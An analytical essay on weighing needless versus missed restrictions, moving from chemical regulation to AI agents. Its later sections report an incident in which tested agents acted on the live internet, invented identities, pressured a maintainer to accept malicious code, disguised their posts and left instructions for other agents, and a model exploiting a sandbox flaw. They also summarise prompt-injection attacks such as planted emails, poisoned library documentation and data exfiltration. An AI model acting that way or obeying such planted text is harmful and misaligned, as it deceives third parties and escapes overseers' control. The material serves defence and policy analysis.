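If a company stops its agent from sending email and nobody would ever have hijacked it, the company has lost a useful tool for nothing. Restricting something that would have done little harm is a false positive. The opposite mistake, a false negative, is failing to restrict something that goes on to do serious harm. Regulators acting on uncertain evidence cannot avoid both mistakes, so they have to decide how many needless restrictions they would accept to prevent one disaster.

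### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that a product will do serious harm, F the cost of a needless restriction and N the cost of a missed one. A regulator who restricts the product makes a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of the mistake is (1 − p) × F. A regulator who does nothing makes a mistake only if the product is harmful, at an expected cost of p × N. Restricting is the better bet when

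p × N > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + N)

If a needless restriction costs $2 million and a missed one costs $50 million, the break-even probability is

2 ÷ (2 + 50) ≈ 0.038

or about 4%. Imagine 20 products, each with a 5% chance of doing serious harm. A regulator who restricts all of them will probably be wrong about 19, at a cost of $38 million. It still comes out ahead, because the one harmful product would have cost $50 million.

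The break-even probability depends heavily on the costs. If a $200,000 approval step would prevent the harm as well as a $2 million ban, the break-even probability falls to 0.4%. It also falls to 0.4% if the ban's cost builds up evenly over ten years and the regulator reliably notices its mistake and lifts the ban after one year. But some harms are reversible too. If the $50 million in harm also builds up evenly over ten years, and the regulator would notice and step in after one year, a missed restriction costs only $5 million. The break-even probability is then 29% for a $2 million ban that nobody will lift. It is 50% when the two mistakes cost the same.

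The economist Talbot Page used a similar model, in which a substance either is a carcinogen or isn't. The National Academies consider this a useful way to show why regulators should balance the two errors, but add that real problems are seldom that simple. The probability is also usually a guess. The rule still helps, because the regulator doesn't need to know whether the probability is 10% or 30% if both are well above the threshold.

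### What better evidence is worth

A regulator can also wait and find out more. Take the same product, with a 10% chance of being harmful and both costs spread evenly over ten years. A two-year study would show whether it is harmful.

| Choice | Expected cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Allow the product for ten years, with no study | 10% × $50 million = $5 million |
| Restrict it for ten years, with no study | 90% × $2 million = $1.8 million |
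| Allow it during the study, then decide | 10% × $10 million = $1 million |
| Restrict it during the study, then decide | 90% × $0.4 million = $0.36 million |

The cheapest course, excluding the price of the study, is to restrict the product for the two years the study takes and then act on the result. This saves $1.44 million compared with a ten-year restriction, so the study is worth up to that amount. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), puts the price of a two-year cancer study on 200 rats at roughly $3 million. At that price the regulator should skip the study and keep the restriction. If all the other costs were a hundred times larger, the study would be worth up to $144 million, and the regulator should pay for it.

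Real studies can also be wrong. Suppose this one detects 80% of harmful products and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it finds no harm, a 10% chance of harm drops to about 2%, which is below the 4% threshold, so the regulator can lift the restriction. A 30% chance drops only to about 8%, so the regulator would keep the restriction whatever the result and has no reason to pay for the study.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough

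Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't just report the facts and leave these costs to regulators. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's examples, anyone would want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

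The obvious reply is that a scientist can state the probability and let someone else act on it. Jeffrey (1956) argued roughly this, saying that scientists don't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Rudner had anticipated the reply, writing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is correct. That seems true but not very damaging to Jeffrey's view, since the scientist can report a range and explain where it came from.

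Douglas makes a better case because she finds the value judgments earlier in the research, before anyone has a probability to report. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of dioxin in rats. Pathologists re-examined the female rats' liver slides twice, in 1980 for the EPA and in 1990 for the paper industry. The three readings of the same slides gave different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify some growths, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result.

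A pathologist can make dioxin look safer or more dangerous than it may be by calling every borderline growth harmless or cancerous. The usual remedy is to hide each animal's dose from the pathologist. That couldn't work fully here, because the livers of animals given the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning and contained most of the borderline growths.

The usual 5% level of statistical significance involves the same choice. A stricter level produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and only a larger or better experiment reduces both. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

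Pathologists could partly address Douglas's point by counting borderline growths separately and letting the regulator choose how to treat them, but someone would still have to decide which growths are borderline. Philosophers still disagree about how far such measures can go. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defend the argument against Brian MacGillivray, who wants risk assessment to be free of values. They maintain that formal methods cannot resolve some trade-offs in research.

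### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution often say it leads regulators to restrict harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation, most of them from a handful of books and articles by such critics.

Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false positive only if it met two conditions. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence" that the risk was not real. They borrowed that phrase from the UN's climate panel, for which it means a confidence of 67 to 95%. They looked first at reviews by international bodies, then at national ones, and at individual studies only if there were no reviews. Their list sorts the cases as follows:

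| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The restriction would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were swine flu, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. The responses to the blight and swine flu were not restrictions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected the blight to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

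President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the flu vaccine, and the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a similar loss, then under the break-even rule the programme was worth starting once the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 3%. Many experts thought the chance was higher, since a new strain had never before appeared without causing a major epidemic. Ford's decision was therefore defensible, even though the programme turned out to be unnecessary.

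The vaccination program also did harm. By mid-December, health officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. The government later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits, which probably cost it about $100 million. One of its advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have greatly reduced the harm and expense of a false alarm, but officials feared they couldn't distribute the doses in time.

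Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects. The FDA was slow to approve it, although reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, by one estimate. Hansen and Tickner reply that better hygiene could achieve much of the same benefit.

The review concludes that false positives are "few and far between" and that fear of them should not stop regulators from taking precautions. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria in an earlier version counted highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or a disputed statistical association as a proven cause. If he is right, some of the 28 risks classified as real belong in a different category.

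The 32 uncertain cases are a bigger problem. It is hard to show that something is harmless, so a needless restriction can remain in this category indefinitely. If regulators had acted in eight of these cases and the products proved harmless, the number of false positives would triple. The definition also leaves out excessive restrictions on real but small risks. It would probably exclude the ban on Red No. 3, because the FDA never concluded that the dye endangered people.

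Hansen and Tickner's review found that four of critics' 88 complaints of over-regulation were valid. Measuring how often regulators over-react would require following up a random sample of restrictions rather than critics' complaints. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so that others could try. The review does show that many of the examples critics favour are poor ones.

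### Saccharin

Of the four false positives, only saccharin involved a regulator restricting a chemical. In 1977, after Canadian studies found that high doses gave rats cancer, the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener. American Heritage's *FDA Targets Saccharine* recounts that officials said they had no choice under the law, which included the Delaney clause. In April the agency offered to allow saccharin as tablets or powder, but not in prepared food and drink. Congress went further and suspended the ban for 18 months, then repeatedly extended the suspension. Saccharin stayed on sale with a label warning that it caused cancer in laboratory animals.

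In 1981 the National Toxicology Program, a US government body, listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people. Researchers later found that tumours in rats given saccharin arose from the chemistry of rat urine. The FDA formally dropped its proposed ban in 1991, but saccharin stayed on the programme's list. An industry group asked the programme to remove it under new criteria that, according to the National Institutes of Health, allowed reviewers to consider how a substance causes cancer. In 1997 the programme's scientific advisers voted 4–3 to keep saccharin on the list. The programme removed it in 2000, and Congress abolished saccharin's warning label that December.

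The EPA still listed saccharin as a hazardous substance in 2003, when food companies petitioned for its removal. The agency agreed in 2010, as KUNC's *Saccharin Sweet Now Comes Without Hazardous Baggage* (2010) reports.

When the programme removed saccharin from its list, Kenneth Olden, the director of the institute responsible, called the original listing "a prudent, protective step" (Los Angeles Times, *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*). He was probably right, because nobody in 1981 could have known that the mechanism in rats did not matter for people, and a label does much less harm than a ban. The ban that the FDA originally proposed would have been a far more harmful mistake, because the United States had already banned cyclamate, the main alternative.

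The label was cheap and easy to reverse, yet it lasted 23 years. The break-even rule treats a restriction as less costly if the regulator can lift it, but that assumes someone will review the evidence and act on it promptly.

Some critics still don't accept that saccharin was a false positive. In the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*, Michael Jacobson, then the group's director, called the delisting "a serious mistake". He cited a large human study by the National Cancer Institute and animal studies that found cancers in several other organs.

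### Has the EU ever acted too early?

ChemSec claimed in May 2025 that there is "not one single example" of the EU acting too early or too forcefully on harmful chemicals. Hansen and Tickner's review offers some support, since the four false positives it identified were all American. But the claim is hard to test, because once a chemical is off the market, companies have little reason to pay for studies that might clear it, and its critics have even less reason to.

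Marx-Stoelting and colleagues warn that the EU's cut-offs for biocides could ban disinfectants that people can use safely, such as ethanol and iodine. Their warning is about possible future decisions, so it doesn't refute ChemSec's claim about past ones.

Needlessly banning ethanol as a disinfectant could lead to deaths from infections. If those deaths would be as bad as the illness that a correct ban would prevent, a ban breaks even when there is a 50% chance that it is correct. A rule that requires the same strength of evidence to ban a disinfectant and a paint additive will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. The biocides law's exceptions, such as the one for essential substances, roughly correct for this.

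### When the replacement is no better

Manufacturers usually replace a banned chemical with another one. If the replacement turns out to be about as harmful, toxicologists call the switch a regrettable substitution.

The standard example is bisphenol A, which has been used in plastics, can linings and the heat-sensitive paper of till receipts. The EU limited its use in that paper from January 2020, and many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, a closely related molecule. Both have two phenol rings, which help them mimic the hormone oestrogen, and they differ mainly in the group of atoms that joins the rings. The EU now puts both in the same category for reproductive harm.

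The break-even rule can take account of this. Let q be the probability that the replacement will do the same serious harm. A regulator who restricts the original product now has to count an expected loss of q × N from the replacement, and the threshold becomes

p > (F + qN) ÷ (F + N)

With the earlier figures and a replacement that has a 10% chance of being harmful, the threshold rises from 4% to about 13%. The original product has to be somewhat more suspect than its replacement, or the ban will probably do more harm than good. A close chemical relative is likely to be nearly as suspect, even if nobody has tested it. It then makes sense either to restrict the whole group, as the EU later did with hazardous bisphenols in food packaging, or to leave the original unrestricted until a better replacement is available.

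Sometimes a regulator can reduce the danger of a substance without finding a replacement for it. Nitrites protect cured meat against the bacteria that cause botulism, but in the body they can form compounds that cause cancer. American regulators considered a ban in the 1970s and decided against it because no single substitute did the same job. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical to block the harmful reaction. Hansen and Tickner report that within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the compounds.

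### What it costs to restrict an agent needlessly

The most obvious loss is the work that restricted agents would have done. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) argues that security concerns are leading many companies and US agencies to delay using agents. He quotes CAISI's view that these concerns "hinder adoption today". Mahmood wants faster adoption but accepts that many of the concerns are legitimate. He describes how an agent from the start-up Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. He does not estimate what the delays cost.

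Even a mild restriction can be expensive. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees whose agents each ask for approval 40 times a day, and each request takes 30 seconds. Every employee loses 20 minutes a day. Over 220 working days, at $60 an hour, that comes to $4.4 million a year. If the approvals guard against a $50 million loss, they are worth having only when the annual chance of that loss is above about 9%. If the agents ask only before irreversible actions, say four times a day, the cost falls to $440,000 and the threshold to just under 1%.

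A ban may also push employees towards tools that their employer hasn't approved. Suppose the company bans agents and 200 of the 1,000 employees keep using them through personal accounts, without a sandbox or logs. If each of them is ten times as likely to cause a breach as an approved user, the ban has doubled the company's risk and removed the records that would reveal the problem. These numbers are invented, but a company could estimate its own from network traffic and an anonymous survey.

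Restrictions on security work also hinder defenders, who need many of the same abilities as attackers. A defender has to find a software flaw before fixing it. If a developer stops its agent from looking for flaws, honest defenders will comply, but some criminals will use stolen accounts or a model that anyone can download and modify.

Many developers try to avoid blocking harmless work by training models to refuse only malicious requests. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a research summary from the AI security company Irregular, describes how this can fail. In its test, two prompts asked for identical actions, including extracting secret credentials and deleting audit logs, but stated different purposes. Three leading models refused one prompt and complied with the other. A model trained this way can refuse a defender who explains the job badly and help an attacker who lies.

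Irregular proposes to judge a request by its technical content instead. Experts would rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it would supply, how much it would help a defender, and how often honest users ask for such things. A developer could then set a policy by choosing cut-offs for these ratings. Irregular expects that a very strict policy, allowing only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, would block many legitimate requests. It gives no refusal rates, so the size of the problem is unclear. The ratings also cover only one prompt at a time, but an attacker can split a harmful job into several innocent-looking requests.

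### When to restrict an ability and when to intervene later

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) is an early account of when developers and governments should restrict what AI can do. It divides misuse into stages: someone acquires an ability and misuses it, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. Restrictions on the ability act at the start. Spam filters and fraud checks then limit the harm, and police and courts respond afterwards.

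Intervening late is generally preferable because more is known by then. A developer can't easily tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or a security consultant, but an investigator can see what the person did with the answer. Restricting an AI agent's abilities makes most sense when later measures would fail, the potential harm is very large, or the restriction hardly affects legitimate users.

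One way to compare the harm a restriction prevents with the benefits it loses is to multiply two ratios. The value ratio divides the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio divides the proportion of misuse the restriction prevents by the proportion of legitimate use it prevents. (The paper that uses this method inverts the second ratio when defining it in words, but its equation is correct.) A restriction is worthwhile if the product is greater than 1.

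Suppose an agent receives 10,000 security requests. A hundred are malicious and do $1,000 of damage each, and the other 9,900 are worth $20 each to honest users. The value ratio is

$100,000 ÷ $198,000 ≈ 0.5

A complete ban stops all use and all misuse, so its targetedness is 1 and the product is 0.5, which means the ban would destroy about twice as much value as it protects. A filter doesn't have to be very accurate to do better. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A filter for malicious requests with those rates would prevent $26,000 of damage and cost honest users $17,820, giving a product of about 1.5.

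This is the break-even rule applied to many requests instead of one product, adjusted for how selectively the restriction blocks harmful ones. It also covers cases where attackers can get around a restriction more easily than defenders. If a limit on finding software flaws reduces defenders' work by 60% and attackers' by only 20%, its targetedness is one third, so the damage from misuse would have to be more than three times the benefit of legitimate use to justify the limit.

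Anderljung and Hazell wrote mainly about models that produce text, images or chemical designs for a person to use. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a tailored message to trick a particular person. They thought it would be hard to stop a model from writing such messages without also blocking ordinary marketing emails. An agent can also send the message, so developers can let it write freely but require approval before it contacts a stranger, or limit how many strangers it can contact in a day. Honest users would lose less from these limits than from a ban on persuasive writing, though the limits would not stop a criminal who runs his own agent.

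Experts seem to share the preference for more targeted measures. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks. Restricting abilities such as web browsing or long-running autonomous work was on the list but did not make the top eight. The top eight did include reporting incidents and sharing security information, which 70 to 91% of the experts agreed would work, depending on the risk. Fewer than a tenth of the experts came from industry, so the result doesn't simply reflect companies' dislike of restrictions. The top eight also included red lines, set by a third party, that would halt development or deployment as soon as a model crossed them.

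## What a demonstrated attack shows about an AI agent

The case for restricting an AI agent usually begins with a demonstration that some attack works. How much the demonstration proves depends on the defenses the attackers faced and how much help they had.

| Where the attack works | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In a benchmark, with a fixed set of simulated tasks and attacks | The model can obey planted text | Whether attacks written for this model would do better |
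| In a realistic test, where people adapt their attacks to the model | How the model holds up against skill and persistence | Whether real attackers would know as much, and whether a finished product would stop them |
| Against a shipped product | The product's own defences fail in at least one configuration | Whether anyone outside research would try it |
| In the hands of real attackers | Somebody has both the motive and the means | How often it happens and what it costs |

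The evidence in the lower rows is closer to actual harm, but it doesn't always reveal more about the agent. A developer may learn less from one clumsy attack by a real criminal than from thousands of attempts in a test.

### The same agent at 11% and at 81%

In January 2025, CAISI published the hijacking tests described earlier. The agents it tested ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now very old, so the results are no guide to current agents, but they show how much an attack's success rate depends on the attacker.

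CAISI started with AgentDojo, a public benchmark from researchers at ETH Zurich. The strongest of the benchmark's standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on others, and the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the benchmark's travel, banking and chat settings, which they hadn't been written for.

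The agent was the same in both tests. Its developer had made it much better at resisting known attacks, and the 11% reflected that. So although a high attack success rate on a benchmark is good evidence of a hazard, a low one is poor evidence that there is none, because a real attacker can write new attacks.

CAISI also took five kinds of malicious task and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had an independent 57% chance, 25 tries would succeed almost without fail:

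1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 1

The average success rate stopped at 80%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked easily. Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than a simple calculation from the single-try rate would imply.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Some of these researchers work for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were among the targets.

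Each of the 41 scenarios began with an agent partway through a job, such as fixing a bug or sorting email. The participant wrote text for one place that an attacker might control, such as a message or part of a web page. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and give no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, a fake marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

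The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights that participants breached every model at least once and that the models differed sharply. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 of the scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13. Successes also kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace, so the participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

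Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. Participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would have to guess both. But the rates average results from novices and experts, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced them, so an expert with the same information could probably beat the average. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a later comparison on one model, Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

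Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bug bounty in which people attack agents in the form companies ship them.

### The rates that developers report

Developers now publish some of these results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that reviewed the card, quotes a rate of 0.41% for adapted attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario.

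That is a large improvement, but whether 0.41% is reassuring depends on how often an attacker can try. Suppose it is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent. An attacker with 200 tries would then succeed more often than not:

1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56

CAISI's repeated attacks suggest that the attempts would not be independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be far above 0.41%.

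Such figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model as the company's most robust to date on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic announced its replacement in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Comparing companies is even harder. When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures in March 2026, only one had published how attack success rates changed between 1 attempt and 200.

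### Attacks on products people use

A product adds its own defences to the model, such as filters and permission prompts, so an attack that works on the model in a test may fail against the product. The product may also have weaknesses that the model doesn't.

A successful attack on an AI agent isn't necessarily evidence about AI, because it may exploit an ordinary software bug. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could trigger one of the assistant's built-in tasks and have it read the user's email, documents and calendar, because the assistant didn't check that a click came from the user. Constantin presents this as one of four attacks in July 2026 that exploited the same flaw. But the developer can fix a missing check on clicks without changing the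 model.

The same month, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published an attack called Friendly Fire that is harder to dismiss as a bug. The institute's *Exploit Brief* explains how its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf turned two popular coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, against their users. Both companies promote their agents for finding security flaws in software, and the attack exploits that use.

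Milanov and Khlaaf added a disguised malicious program to a copy of an open-source library, along with documentation that made the program look like part of a routine security check. Then they asked the agent to test the library's security. The agent read the documentation, inspected the program, decided it was safe and ran it. An attacker who gets an agent to do this can run commands on the user's machine.

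The researchers designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked without changes on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In some runs the newer Claude models noticed something wrong with the added files but ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injection, neither found it.

The attack needed no plug-ins or unusual settings, but it required a mode in which an AI classifier approves commands that seem safe and refers the rest to the user. Both companies offer this mode as a safer alternative to letting the agent run unchecked, and it suits long jobs that nobody wants to supervise. The result is therefore relevant to how people use these products.

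Milanov and Khlaaf's demonstration has limits. They report that the attack succeeded "numerous times" but give no success rate. They planted the program in their own copy of the library, and they stopped once it had run and did not try to break out of a sandbox. As evidence that a criminal could poison a real library, they cite recent cases of criminals doing so, including one that affected more than 5,500 software repositories.

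They also mention a case that belongs in the last row of the table. In May 2026 the news site Ars Technica reported that the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, had planted an instruction for AI coding agents to delete code. He was annoyed with people who rely on these agents. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. The case shows that people outside research plant such text, though this attempt was much cruder than Friendly Fire and at least one product could handle it.

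### From "it worked" to "it is built in"

The AI Now Institute draws a sweeping conclusion from Friendly Fire. It argues that frontier models "cannot distinguish between untrusted data and safe instructions", that this limitation is inherent in their architecture, and that developers can't fix it in the model. It advises organisations not to use agents in sensitive settings such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

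One successful attack can refute a claim that an agent is immune, but it can't show that the weakness is inherent. The Chrome flaw was also attacked successfully, and it has an obvious fix. Better evidence for an inherent weakness comes from how the models work and how widely the attacks succeed.

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart by rule, but an AI agent's model receives its instructions and the material it reads in a single stream of text. Developers can label a passage as information only, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat it that way, according to *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers. The guide quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on attacks that exploit this weakness: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

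The competition supports the same conclusion. Participants breached all 13 models, which came from nine developers. One family of near-identical attacks, in which participants told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, on the other models, where success rates ranged from 44% to 81%. Attacks should not carry over so well if each company had made its own mistakes.

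Current models can tell instructions from data most of the time, but nobody knows how to make them do it every time. They failed in about 3% of the competition's attempts, or rather more if harmful actions that the agent didn't manage to hide are included. Claude Code recognised the jqwik instruction as an injected one. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one. Dziemian and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's general ability and its resistance, and think that training matters more.

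In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) writes that it is "not known how to completely secure" agents. This is more careful than the AI Now Institute's claim because it describes current knowledge. The institute predicts that developers can never fix the problem in the model, and Friendly Fire is weak evidence for that prediction. The difference may not matter much to a regulator deciding what to allow this year.

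It matters more whether the weakness belongs to the model or to the agent. The EU's courts faced a similar question when they considered whether titanium dioxide's hazard, which appears only under certain conditions, is intrinsic. An agent's tendency to obey planted text is as intrinsic as any of its properties, since it comes with the model wherever the model is used. But its ability to steal files or damage a computer isn't intrinsic, because it depends on what access the person who sets up the agent gives it. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for defences outside the model, including designs that prevent untrusted text from influencing the agent's choice of actions.

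### Does an inherent weakness rule out safe use?

Software engineers already build reliable systems from parts they don't trust. Rescorla describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. If that works, an agent can be safe to use even though its model can't be trusted.

The best-known way to limit the damage is to prevent an agent from having all three parts of what the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a company whose customer support system copies messages from the public into an internal task list. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions to look for passwords or similar secrets and post them as a comment. When an employee asks an agent to go through the tasks, the agent follows the hidden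 instructions, and the attacker reads the secrets because outsiders can see the comments.

The company could stop this theft at any of three points without making the model better at recognising planted text. It could keep public messages out of the list, so the attacker couldn't reach the agent. It could deny the agent access to secrets, so the agent would have nothing to post. Or it could prevent the agent from writing anything outsiders can see, so the secrets would stay inside the company.

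Removing one of the three is harder than it sounds. A coding agent has to see the code, which may be confidential. An agent that can't send email may still be able to leak data by requesting a web page whose address contains the data. A browser agent logged in to the user's accounts almost inevitably has all three.

The guide suggests splitting the work instead. One session studies the company's code and writes down what it needs to know, a second searches the web without access to the code, and a third uses the results to write a fix. Splitting the work adds some effort for the user, but each session lacks at least one part of the combination. It is essential that a person reads the notes passed between sessions, because planted text could otherwise travel from the second session to the third.

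The trifecta also covers only theft. Friendly Fire needs only untrusted content and permission to run programs, not private data or a way to send anything out. The jqwik instruction would have destroyed code, and the email in the competition made the user miss a deadline. A better general rule would be to consider the worst the agent could do after reading something hostile. Removing any one of the trifecta's three parts can protect secrets, but preventing sabotage requires limiting what the agent can change.

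For a security review, one answer is to run the agent in a sandbox, a disposable machine that holds only the library and has no connection to the company's network. If the agent runs a malicious program there, the attacker gains control of an almost empty computer. The AI Now Institute replies that sandboxes have flaws too, and cites two that researchers found in Claude Code's. Anthropic provided more recent evidence for this in September, when it disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it wasn't supposed to see, though the company rated the incident low in severity. The attack is therefore still possible with a sandbox, but the attacker needs a second flaw as well as the first.

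The institute shares the Frontier Model Forum's worry about human approval, and adds that people without security training wouldn't recognise the danger. The objection is weaker if the agent asks for approval only before it does something irreversible.

The institute's detailed recommendations are less absolute than its summary. They advise against letting an agent read untrusted data if it can also run any program, reach security-critical systems, or produce output that feeds into automated systems or security decisions without proper checks. This rule also restricts combinations, so it does not rule out an agent that reads hostile material but can do very little, or one that can do a great deal but reads only material its owner trusts.

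The case for keeping agents out of cyber defence altogether also depends on the claim that their benefits are unproven. The institute describes claims about AI's power to attack as "yet-to-be-substantiated", and so sees little need for AI in defence. Rescorla disagrees. He writes that models are very effective at finding and exploiting flaws and that attackers currently have the advantage. If he is right, a company that stops using agents to check its software will leave some flaws for attackers' agents to find. Friendly Fire provides no evidence either way, because it doesn't measure how many flaws the agents find or how often a criminal would turn them against their users.

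### When the agent is the attacker

In all of these demonstrations, an outsider subverts somebody's agent. In July 2026 AISI accidentally produced evidence of a different danger when agents it was testing attacked people outside the test. AISI frankly describes the attacks in its *Incident Report*.

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing how well an agent can hack. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with open internet access and with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

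In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. According to Willison (2026), who quotes from AISI's technical report, the agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of its task. It also sent people malicious files and left instructions meant for other people's AI agents.

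The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public tried it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. AISI's security staff noticed the activity only on July 28, three days after it began, when they saw data leaving through an anonymity network. They stopped every run within an hour.

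Because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, the incident is better evidence of what agents may do unprompted than a test in which researchers order a model to attack. Unlike a test on a simulated network, it is also evidence about real targets.

However, the conditions were unusual. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI isn't sure whether the agent knew the people were real. It stresses that the public can't buy these models in the configurations it tested, and that the agents didn't break out of a sandbox, because AISI had given them internet access. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that access and the missing filters.

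In AISI's tests, 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3%). But AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The 9 runs are therefore not independent samples of how Mythos 5 behaves, and another set of 43 might have included no such runs or many more.

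The incident does show a capacity for harm and some of the conditions under which it appears. AISI is responding mainly by changing those conditions, with tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The same remedy works for a hijacked agent, for the same reason. But like other limits that an operator sets, it does nothing about an agent that a criminal runs.

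### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed, not a measure of how dangerous an agent is. The rate also depends on what researchers count as an attempt and as a success.

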